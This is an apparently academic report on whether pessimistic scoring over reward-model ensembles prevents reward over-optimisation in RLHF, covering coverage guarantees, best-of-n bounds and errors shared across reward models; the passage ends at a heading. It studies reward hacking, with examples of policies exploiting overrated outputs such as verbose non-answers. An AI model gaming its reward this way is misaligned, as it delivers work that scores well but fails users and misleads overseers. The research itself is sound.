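# Whether pessimism over reward uncertainty survives highly capable optimisers

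## Learned rewards, over-optimisation and the pessimistic remedy

Pessimism over reward uncertainty is a way of training an AI system when the measure of success is an estimate. Developers have no formula for whether a language model is helpful or truthful, so they collect human judgements of its outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well on the second. The predictions contain errors, and some outputs score well only because of them. A pessimistic method keeps several plausible versions of the measure and uses them to give each output a cautious score. Researchers disagree about whether this still works when the system being trained is very good at finding outputs that score well.

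The true reward of an output is its actual value by the designers' standards, which nobody observes completely. The reward model is the learned function that estimates the true reward. The policy is the system that produces the outputs, and training pushes it towards high scores. The estimate need not come from people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two other sources in current use: judgements by another AI model, and automatic checkers such as unit tests for code. These have gaps too; for example, a checker that looks only at final answers scores a lucky guess as highly as a sound derivation.

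### From comparisons to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the scores r of the two outputs into the probability of each choice:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂))

Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

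The formula uses only the differences between scores, which causes trouble once there is more than one reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two reward models could therefore agree on every comparison and still give scores ten points apart, which would make the lower of the two scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during fitting that pulls the scores of the two responses in each comparison towards a sum of zero, which gives all the models a common zero point.

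The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of outputs that users see without changing the policy. The change is usually measured by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) drew up to 12,500 outputs per prompt and reached about 8.4 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

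Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales. A smaller β therefore lets differences in score change the probabilities more. If one output scores five points above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 148 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.5. The penalty restrains the policy but does not correct errors in the reward model. It is the same whether the policy moves towards a real improvement or towards an error, and Eisenstein and colleagues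 observe that developers want the policy to move when the improvement is well founded.

Optimising against a reward model nearly always raises the score that model gives. The true reward tends to rise too for a while, then often falls. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned score still rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. To observe it without collecting large numbers of human labels, they use a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and train smaller reward models on its labels.

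*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses an example with a handful of possible outputs, where every quantity can be calculated exactly. The policy starts with an average true reward of 0.31, and the learned score overrates two poor outputs that are rare at the start. As optimisation strengthens, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Selecting the highest-scoring of several draws raises it to 0.68, but with more draws it falls towards 0.10 as the selection settles on one of the overrated outputs. When the largest error is instead on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

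The same pattern occurs in real training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics with the average score of four evaluator models as its reward. Over a long run, that average kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. According to Wang and colleagues, this pattern arises because strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends on surface features that happened to accompany quality in the familiar cases.

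### Pessimistic scores

Ordinary RLHF treats the fitted reward model as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a minimal example of the uncertainty this ignores. The first of two actions has a very slightly higher estimated reward than the second, but its estimate is much more uncertain. Maximising the estimated reward always selects the first action, no matter how uncertain the estimate is.

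A pessimistic method starts from an uncertainty set, the reward models that are plausible given the data. In practice this is usually an ensemble. Coste and colleagues, for instance, train five reward models on identical data and vary only the random seed. The method then needs a rule to combine the models' scores, and the simplest is to take the minimum. Coste and colleagues argue that if even one model does not overestimate an output's reward, this rule prevents the optimiser from exploiting the others' errors. A milder rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which lowers an output's score where the models disagree about it. (Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, which penalises large disagreements more heavily.) The other common choice is a low quantile of a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the data, such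 as the score that an output's reward exceeds with 95% probability.

Take five reward models and two outputs:

| Output | True reward | Scores from the five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| B | 0 | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.05 |

Four of the five reward models score B about right. The fifth scores it six points too high, which puts B ahead of A on the mean, 1.3 to 1.0. Taking the minimum puts A ahead, 0.9 to −0.1. The standard-deviation rule also puts A ahead, even with a small penalty, since any multiple above about 0.13 reverses the order.

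These rules can all be derived from one formula. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the less favourable reward models but incurs a penalty, weighted by c, for departing from the original distribution. With the penalty included, the adversary can lower an output's score to −c log E[exp(−r/c)], where r is the score from a reward model and E is the average over the reward models. This formula approaches the minimum score as c approaches zero and the mean as c grows without limit. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, which is the rule of Coste and colleagues with the variance multiplier set to 1/(2c).

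B's scores are far from normally distributed, so the variance version is inaccurate. With c at 1, the exact formula gives B a score of 0.34, while the variance version gives −1.47, which is lower than the score from any of the five reward models. The error is harmless here because B should lose anyway, but the same calculation would reject a good output that one reward model scores far above the others.

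The quantile rule has a longer history outside language models. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) cites work from 2008 onwards on policies that do well under the worst plausible reward function, and itself trains policies to balance expected performance against the average over the worst part of the distribution. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of what a low quantile can catch. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to infer a posterior over reward functions for Atari games from ranked demonstrations, then evaluates several policies under that posterior. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a predicted average return of 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best trained policy, apparently because most of the inferred reward functions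 gave a small reward for every moment the game went on. The do-nothing policy actually scored zero. Its 5th percentile return was −1557.1, against 31.5 for the trained policy, so its flaw was visible in the low quantile but not in the average.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling by keeping the output whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. It proves that the shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

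A low quantile helps only if the distribution describes ignorance about the true reward. Hahami and colleagues state the general condition that a pessimistic score is only as informative as the posterior behind it. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trains a reward model that outputs a distribution, but its spread represents disagreement among raters, which would remain after any amount of further data. A reply that all raters like for a bad reason has a narrow distribution, so even its low quantile is high.

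### The case against pessimism

Another output, C, has a true reward of 0 and scores of 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0. Its minimum score is 2.9. The scores hardly vary, so subtracting a standard deviation takes off almost nothing, and C beats A under every rule above. Whether pessimism survives a capable optimiser depends on whether the optimiser finds outputs like C, which all five reward models overrate.

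The case for answering yes has four premises.

1. There are outputs that every reward model in the uncertainty set scores highly and that are in fact bad.
2. A sufficiently strong optimiser reaches them.
3. The pessimistic score ranks them above the good outputs that were also within reach.
4. The designers cannot repair the set in time to prevent the harm.

The argument needs all four, so a defender of pessimism has only to break one.

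Every reward model in a small ensemble can overrate the same output. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example, a long-winded reply that fails to answer the user but received a positive score from all five of their reward models. Closer inspection of the scores would not have revealed the problem. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that scores alone cannot identify an error common to all the evaluators, because lowering an output's true quality and raising every evaluator's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. But the five reward models were similar, and a much broader set might include at least one that gives the long-winded reply a low score.

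An output that exploits the reward model is also dangerous only if the optimiser can find it. One that the policy would produce once in a billion draws is no danger under best-of-16. Reinforcement learning is more worrying. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each training update starts from where the last one ended. After enough updates, outputs that were extremely rare at the start can become common.

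The ranking premise matters because pessimism fails only when the unanimous error is large enough to rank a bad output above the good alternatives. If C had scored 0.8 on all five reward models, all five would still have been wrong about it by a wide margin, but A would have won with its minimum of 0.9 and no harm would have followed. There is some reason to expect that heavy optimisation will often find errors that are large enough, because the search favours the highest-scoring output and a large error is one way for an output to score highly. But this depends on how the errors and the good outputs are distributed, and it needs separate evidence.

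The best defence of pessimism is that its errors can be corrected. In Breakout, another of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues found that the quantile rule at first ranked a useless policy above a good one. A policy that never released the ball, and so scored nothing, had a 5th percentile return of 1.0. A policy that scored 401 had one of −370.2, probably because it played far better than any demonstration and hit bricks that none of them had reached. The researchers then added two ranked demonstrations, one from each policy, and inferred the posterior again. The figures became −13.5 for the idle policy and 289.1 for the good one. Two labels were enough, but the researchers had seen both behaviours and could tell which was better. We can't safely assume either condition when a policy's bad outputs also look good to people, or when its first serious failure cannot be undone.

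Two other worries about pessimism are often confused with this argument. One is that caution fades, because the plausible reward models come to agree as data accumulate, and a pessimistic score turns into an ordinary one. The other is that caution prevents all action, because a set of reward models broad enough to include every danger will include, for almost any new action, one on which that action is a disaster. Both arise in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), which describes an agent, designed with Marcus Hutter, that can hand decisions to a human mentor. The probability that the agent consults the mentor tends to zero over time. A more pessimistic setting makes it wait for more observations before it acts at all, and at a setting high enough to be safe it might never do much better than the human.

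## When a pessimistic score protects against any optimiser

Output C beats A because its pessimistic score, 2.9, is far above its true reward of 0. Pessimism is safe against any optimiser, however strong, as long as the pessimistic score does not exceed the true reward on any output the optimiser can reach. This report calls that condition coverage.

### The coverage lemma

Write L(y) for the pessimistic score of an output y and r*(y) for its true reward. Suppose that L(y) ≤ r*(y) for every reachable y, and that the optimiser selects the output ŷ with the highest L. Then for any reachable alternative y₀,

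r*(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y₀)

The left-hand inequality follows from applying coverage to ŷ. The right-hand one holds because no output has a higher pessimistic score than ŷ. Neither depends on how many outputs the optimiser examined or how sophisticated its search was.

If A and B were the only outputs, the minimum rule would satisfy the condition, since it scores both below their true rewards. Any optimiser that maximised the minimum would obtain a true reward of at least 0.9, the minimum score of A. The mean violates the condition on B, the output with the highest mean score. If a search stops at an output whose score is η below the maximum, the true reward is still at least L(y₀) − η. Under coverage, a stronger search therefore improves the guarantee by reducing η.

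Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of past data, relies on the same argument. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) applies it to whole policies. Let V(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, V̂(π) a pessimistic estimate of it, π̂ the policy with the highest estimate and π* the best policy. The shortfall of π̂ splits into three parts:

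V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive because π̂ maximises V̂, and the last cannot be positive because V̂ never exceeds V. The shortfall is therefore at most V(π*) − V̂(π*), the amount by which the estimate undervalues the best policy.

The score must stay below the true reward on every reachable output (coverage), but it needs to be close to the true reward on only one good output. Scoring every output −1,000 satisfies coverage but guarantees nothing useful. If one good output instead gets a score just below its true reward, and the rest stay at −1,000, the optimiser's result is guaranteed to be almost as good as that output.

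Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so proofs for RLHF bound how much better each output is than some reference, such as the average output in the data. Subtracting the same reference's reward from every output to a given prompt doesn't change their ranking, so the lemma still holds.

The true reward can fall below the guaranteed level L(y₀) only if the optimiser selects an output whose pessimistic score exceeds its true reward. Otherwise, the true reward may rise and fall as the search gets stronger, but it stays at or above L(y₀). However, a stronger optimiser also reaches more outputs, and coverage may fail on the new ones.

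### Coverage on average and coverage everywhere

Designers can check a score only on a sample of outputs, which mostly shows how the score behaves in typical cases. Suppose the bound fails on 1 output in 10,000 and those outputs have the highest scores. Best-of-n then selects one of them whenever at least one appears among the n draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% at n = 100, 63% at n = 10,000 and over 99.99% at n = 100,000. A check on 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of including none of these failures and so finding nothing wrong.

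Suppose also that the reward model overrates these outputs by 10 points and scores all others correctly. Its average error is 0.001 points and its mean squared error is 0.01, but the output that best-of-10,000 selects is overrated by 6.3 points on average.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general account of this gap. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error over outputs drawn from the starting policy, and they compare best-of-n with any better policy π*. The shortfall from π* is at most, up to a constant factor,

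R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward and C measures how rarely the starting policy produces what π* produces. If π* always gives one particular output, and the starting policy gives that output once in 1,000 draws, C is 1,000. The left-hand term falls as n grows, because a good output becomes more likely to appear among the draws. The right-hand term rises, because more draws bring in rarer outputs, and a reward model can be badly wrong about rare outputs without much effect on its average error. Huang and colleagues also prove that the rise is real. For any n there are cases in which C is small and the shortfall is of order √n · ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Low average error therefore does not ensure a small shortfall once selection is strong.

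An average error can nevertheless support a guarantee if pessimism applies to whole policies. Write C(π) for the same rarity measure applied to any policy π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the outputs of π is at most √(C(π) ε²). The quantity

L(π) = average score of π − √(C(π) ε²)

therefore never exceeds the true average reward of any policy, and the lemma applies. The shortfall from π* is at most 2√(C(π*) ε²). In the example above, a policy that gave only the overrated outputs would have a C of 10,000, so its penalty would be √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10 points, which is exactly the amount of the overrating.

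Huang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that works with a single reward model. It subtracts β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the starting policy that equals (C(π) − 1)/2. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is a number chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws n outputs to estimate λ, then goes through the draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

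This multiplier is linear in the score, whereas the KL penalty's is exponential, and the difference is large for rare outputs. If β is 0.5 in the same example, and the overrated outputs score 10 while all the others score 0, the KL penalty multiplies the relative probability of an overrated output by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the policy produces hardly anything else. Under the chi-squared penalty the multiplier is about 21, and the policy produces overrated outputs about 0.2% of the time. A larger β would help the KL version here, but Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no value of β gives it the same guarantee. With a suitable β, the shortfall of their algorithm is at most proportional to √(C(π*) ε²). For any fixed β, its performance also never drops below a certain level, however large n becomes.

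The score of each overrated output is as wrong as before. The protection comes from limiting how far the policy can concentrate on rare outputs, and the limit applies equally to excellent ones. Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any method that works only from the starting policy and the reward model, there is a case with a shortfall of at least ¼√(Cε²), which is 0.79 when C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1. The best β also depends on ε, which nobody can measure exactly without observing the true reward.

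In their experiments, the benefit depended on the reward model. They drew 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n selection reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with the starting policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a gain within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant, even with the best β the researchers had found for each comparison.

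### Lower bounds for every output

Other guarantees do bound the reward of each output, and they do it by assuming that the true reward has a known form. The standard result for RLHF comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In its simplest version it has four assumptions:

1. The true reward is linear, r*(y) = θ*·φ(y). Here φ is a known, fixed rule that turns a prompt and output into d numbers, called features, and θ* is an unknown list of d weights.
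2. The features and the weights have bounded size.
3. Raters choose between outputs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from r*.
4. The compared outputs differ from one another in every direction of the feature space.

Let θ̂ be the weights that make the raters' n choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂ whose radius shrinks as √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The pessimistic value of a policy π is its lowest average reward under any weights in the ellipsoid, which works out as

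estimated average reward − radius × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π) − v)‖

where φ(π) is the average of the features over the policy's outputs, v is a reference point and Σ records how much the compared outputs differed in each direction. The theorem states that the policy with the highest pessimistic value has a shortfall of at most

constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π*) − v)‖

where γ is a number that gets smaller as the range of possible rewards gets wider.

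The proof uses the lemma. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the lowest value over the ellipsoid cannot exceed the true value, so coverage holds. It holds for every output at once, including outputs that no rater has seen, because the same d weights determine all the rewards. A finite number of comparisons can therefore rule out errors on a practically unlimited number of outputs, but this argument depends entirely on the reward's linear form.

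The last factor in the theorem measures data coverage, which requires the training data to include enough examples like a good policy's outputs. The factor is small if the comparisons varied the features that distinguish the best policy's outputs from the reference, and large if they did not. Data coverage ensures that the guaranteed floor is high enough to be useful, whereas coverage prevents the optimiser from gaining from overrated outputs.

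The number γ strongly affects how many comparisons are needed. If the largest possible reward rises from 1 to 5, the same guarantee requires about 875 times as many comparisons. This is because nearly every rater prefers an output that is far better than the alternative, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises reward under θ̂, without pessimism, has an average shortfall of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For problems of this type with good data coverage, they prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

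Without a shared form such as linearity, each output needs its own bound, and all the bounds must hold at once, which is harder than each one usually holding. If each of 100 lower bounds has an independent 2.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 92%. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) widens its margins to allow for this. In one of its examples, the margin for an action that never appears in the data is √(2 log(2A/ξ)) times the largest possible reward, where A is the number of actions and ξ is the permitted chance of any failure. With ξ at 5%, the multiplier is 4.1 for a hundred actions and 5.9 for a million, so protecting far more actions against chance errors in the data requires only a slightly wider margin. But an action outside the data scores below the worst possible reward, so such a method can only select actions that someone has already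 tried, which would exclude almost every reply a language model could write.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy still implies a reward for each response, based on how much training raised that response's probability. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* presents a method called PEPO, which divides the comparisons into separate parts, trains one policy on each with a slight downward adjustment, and takes the lowest implied reward. The paper proves that, with enough policies, this minimum underestimates every response's advantage over the average response in the data, for all prompts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

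The number of policies required is 3.5 × log(XA²/δ), for X prompts and A possible responses. With 100 of each and δ at 5%, that is 59 policies. The formula relies on the policies' errors being independent, which is achieved by using separate parts of the data. If each policy had a one-in-four chance of underestimating a given quantity, the chance that all 59 overestimated it would be about 4 in 100 million, low enough to protect all the combinations together. The calculation would not hold for reward models whose errors have a common cause.

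The result also shows that pessimism reduces the amount of data needed. PEPO needs more comparisons the rarer one good policy's responses are in the data, whereas the number plain DPO needs depends on the policy whose responses are rarest. Suppose a good policy always gives a response that makes up one in 50 of the responses in the data, while some other possible response makes up one in a million. The measure of rarity is then 50 for PEPO and at least a million for DPO. The difference comes from the lemma's asymmetry, because the pessimistic score has to be accurate only for the good policy.

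PEPO's proof applies to the tabular setting, where nothing learned about one response carries over to another. The data requirement grows with XA², which is far beyond any real dataset when the responses are paragraphs of text. In the experiments, ensembles of two or three policies stopped the decline in quality that plain DPO showed over training, and on two of the language models a larger ensemble did worse because each policy had less data. These ensembles are much smaller than the proof requires, so the theorem does not explain their success. The paper leaves open whether the same guarantee holds for more general policies when the source of the data is unknown. Existing proofs for general policies assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy.

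### Limited data and the wrong model class

Confidence sets of this kind measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data, and they do it well when their assumptions hold. In simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Their average length fell from 2.55 with 200 comparisons to 1.26 with 600. But the simulated raters followed a linear reward with the same features as the fitted model, so the true reward was guaranteed to be in the model class.

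When the true reward is outside the class, the intervals still shrink with more data, but around a wrong value. Suppose that the true reward is zero for an empty reply, rises by one point for every hundred words up to 300 words, and falls by one point for every hundred words after that. A 1,000-word reply then has a true reward of −4. The reward model is linear in length, and the raters have compared only replies of up to 300 words. Suppose that after 1,000 comparisons the plausible range for the gain per hundred words is 0.8 to 1.2. The pessimistic score is then 2.4 for a 300-word reply and 8 for a 1,000-word reply, so the optimiser writes 1,000 words. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons of the same kind makes the violation of coverage worse, because the range narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02 and the pessimistic score of the long reply rises to 9.8.

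The remedy in this example is to widen the class by adding a second feature, the number of words beyond 300, with a weight anywhere between −5 and 5 points per hundred words. No comparison included a reply over 300 words, so the whole range remains plausible and the pessimistic score uses −5. With the same 1,000 comparisons, the long reply now scores 8 − 35 = −27, the 300-word reply keeps its 2.4, and the optimiser selects the best length. Pessimism succeeds because the set now contains the true reward, but a designer would add the feature only if they suspected that length might matter.

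Distributional reward models, such as Dorka's, do not remove the problem. Hahami and colleagues describe two ways to build them. One is an ensemble, though with five members the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. The other keeps a network's features fixed and infers a bell-shaped posterior over the weights of its last layer. This Bayesian method is related to the linear model above and, like that model, cannot account for anything the features do not represent.

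Hahami and colleagues also require calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They note that ordinary preference training damages it, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label. Even good calibration usually holds only on average. A 5th-percentile score that is calibrated over ordinary outputs exceeds the true reward on 5% of them, and if those happen to have the highest scores, best-of-100 selects one of them 99.4% of the time. With an exact posterior, the true reward would have a 95% chance, given the data, of being at least the score for whichever output the optimiser selected, because the optimiser has no information that the posterior leaves out. But a posterior is exact only if the prior gives the correct probability to each possible true reward, which is stricter than requiring the true reward to be somewhere in the class.

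The proofs give even less assurance for reward models in actual use. Training normally changes a neural network's features as well as its last layer, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may then be impossible to apply directly. They suggest approximations, including the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An ensemble is another approximation, but outside special settings such as PEPO's, no confidence theorem ensures that its members disagree wherever they are wrong.

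## Errors that all the reward models share

Output C has a true reward of 0 and output A has a true reward of 1, but C scores higher because all five reward models overrate it. Each model's score for C contains a shared error of 3 and an individual error of at most 0.1. A's scores have individual errors of the same size but no shared error. C therefore leads by 2 points on both the mean and the minimum. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.063 for both outputs, so subtracting any multiple of it from the mean still leaves C 2 points ahead.

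Other ways of combining the scores do no better when every reward model raises its score for one output by the same amount.

- The lowest score is still the lowest, so the minimum rises by s. The median and every other quantile also rise by s.
- The mean rises by s, and each score stays equally far from the mean. The standard deviation and the variance do not change, so the mean minus any multiple of either rises by s.
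- The adversary's formula, −c log E[exp(−r/c)], becomes −c log(exp(−s/c) · E[exp(−r/c)]), which is the old value plus s.

Pessimism of this kind therefore removes none of the shared error. This is dangerous when all the models make errors on some outputs and not on others, because those errors can change the ranking. If the models overrated every output by 3 points, the ranking would stay the same and the error would be harmless.

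No rule that uses only the scores can solve the problem. An output D with a true reward of 3 and the same individual errors as C would get the same five scores as C, so any such rule must treat the two alike. If it ranks C below A, it also ranks D below A, and loses 2 points of true reward whenever the output is really D. Afrin and Shihab prove this limit for scores in general. Telling C from D requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a check of the answer itself.

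### How much protection an ensemble gives

The preprint by Afrin and Shihab also works out how much an ensemble helps when part of the error is shared. Suppose there are J models, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

and the effective number of models is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

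The effective number of models is the number of models with independent errors whose mean would be equally accurate. With five models, each with error variance σ², and a correlation ρ of 0.6 between their errors, the variance of the mean error is 0.68σ² and the effective number is about 1.5. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred have an effective number of 1.66, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.67.

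The rest of the error appears as disagreement between the models. If they have a common scale and zero point, the expected variance of their scores for one output is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, or 0.32σ² in the example. This variance and the variance of the mean error add up to σ². As the correlation rises, more of the error is in the mean and less is in the disagreement, which is the only part a pessimistic rule can penalise. Models that rarely disagree may therefore be accurate or may share the same errors.

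Under the minimum rule, coverage fails when all the models overrate the same output, because the minimum then exceeds the true reward. The last column below shows how often this happens with five models, assuming that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that every pair of models has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of models | Share of error variance visible as disagreement | Outputs that all five overrate |
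|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 56% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 32% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 8% | 35% |

If their errors were independent, a hundred reward models would all overrate about one output in 10³⁰, compared with about one in 40 if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. Best-of-n would then easily find outputs that all the models overrate, although many of the errors would be small.

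Afrin and Shihab connect these variances to search. Let an optimiser draw K candidates and keep the one with the highest mean score. Apart from any error that is constant for the prompt, the expected overstatement of that candidate, meaning its score minus its true quality, is at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the mean's error if errors follow a bell curve. With v at 0.68σ², the bound is about 2.5σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for a million. Five models with independent errors would bring these down to about 1.4σ and 2.4σ. The same bound applies to the minimum, and to the mean minus any penalty, because neither can exceed the mean on any output.

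The effective number of models also determines how many more candidates an optimiser can search before the ensemble's bound reaches that of a single model. Since v is σ² divided by the effective number, the ensemble's bound reaches the single-model value for K candidates when the optimiser draws K raised to the power of the effective number. For K = 100, this takes ten billion candidates with five independent models, but only about 870 if the models' correlation is 0.6.

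This is an upper limit, and actual overstatement can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated bell-curve errors in 120 configurations, with 50,000 prompts in each, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. This is partly because selection also favours good candidates, and a high score that comes from quality involves no overstatement. The bound assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, and overstatement can grow much faster if they are more common.

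The search may also adapt to earlier scores, as long as the next candidate's error still averages zero and is no more variable than before, given everything the optimiser has observed. A policy that has learned what the reward models overrate will break this condition, because its next outputs will have positive errors on average. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude training in which the policy changes in response to the evaluators and the condition fails.

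### The audit of real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab tested five evaluators on 320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard set with known answers. They used 200 of the problems to fit and calibrate the methods and kept 120 for the final test. A very small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem.

On 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one candidate was correct. Selecting by the mean of the five evaluators' scores gave a correct answer on 12 problems, selecting by the minimum on 13, and selecting by the best single evaluator on 9. Random selection would have given about 4, since only 3% of the small model's answers were correct. None of the ways of combining scores was reliably better than the plain mean. However, the ensemble selected correct answers more often than the average single evaluator, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8),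 and overstated the quality of the selected answers less.

An earlier audit in the same preprint estimated directly that four reward models, two built on DeBERTa and the others on Gemma and Mistral, had an effective number of about 1.5. Averaging four models instead of using one reduced the overstatement in scores by 33% with one answer-writing model and 46% with another. It reduced the loss of quality compared with the best available candidate by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

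These estimates depend on what stands in for the true reward. The earlier audit used another reward model, and Afrin and Shihab show that such a substitute makes shared error look larger than it is. When the substitute is wrong about an answer, all four reward models appear to be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the substitute's errors are independent of theirs, its error variance is added to the estimated shared variance, and disagreement is unchanged. Two substitutes with independent errors would solve the problem, but such a pair is hard to find. The scores of two candidates had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

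The test on GSM8K avoids this difficulty by checking answers exactly, but it covers only one task, one weak model generating the answers, and at most 32 candidates. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use their theory to derive a guaranteed limit on the error for this task. With 80 pairs of answers for calibration, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scale. They estimate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs.

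### Where shared errors come from

Reward models in an ensemble usually have a lot in common. If they are all trained on the same comparisons, and the raters preferred confident answers whether or not those answers were correct, every model learns that preference. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters makes the models agree on it more closely.

PEPO trains each of its policies on a separate portion of the comparisons. Doing the same with reward models makes their chance errors independent, but every portion still reflects the raters' habits. New raters help only if they make different mistakes, and two groups who cannot follow a long proof may both be impressed by its style. Reward models also tend to start from language models with similar architectures and training text, so they may generalise similarly to outputs that no rater has seen, even when their preference data have nothing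 in common.

*Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traces dependence between model families to overlapping pretraining text, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and similar alignment training methods. The audit also found that judges wrongly approved answers more often when they were more closely tied to the model that wrote the answers. This matters for pessimism because the policy and the reward models that score it commonly have the same kind of origin.

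Different types of evaluator can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how ordinary language models and another kind of automated judge, called decision models, grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. The paper lists possible causes, including overlapping training, overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot show which of them were responsible.

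Pessimism doesn't correct an error that all the reward models share, whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. More varied pretraining could help if the models learned the same misconception from the same text, but not if it came from the raters. If an output is hard to judge, even independently built evaluators may all misjudge it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

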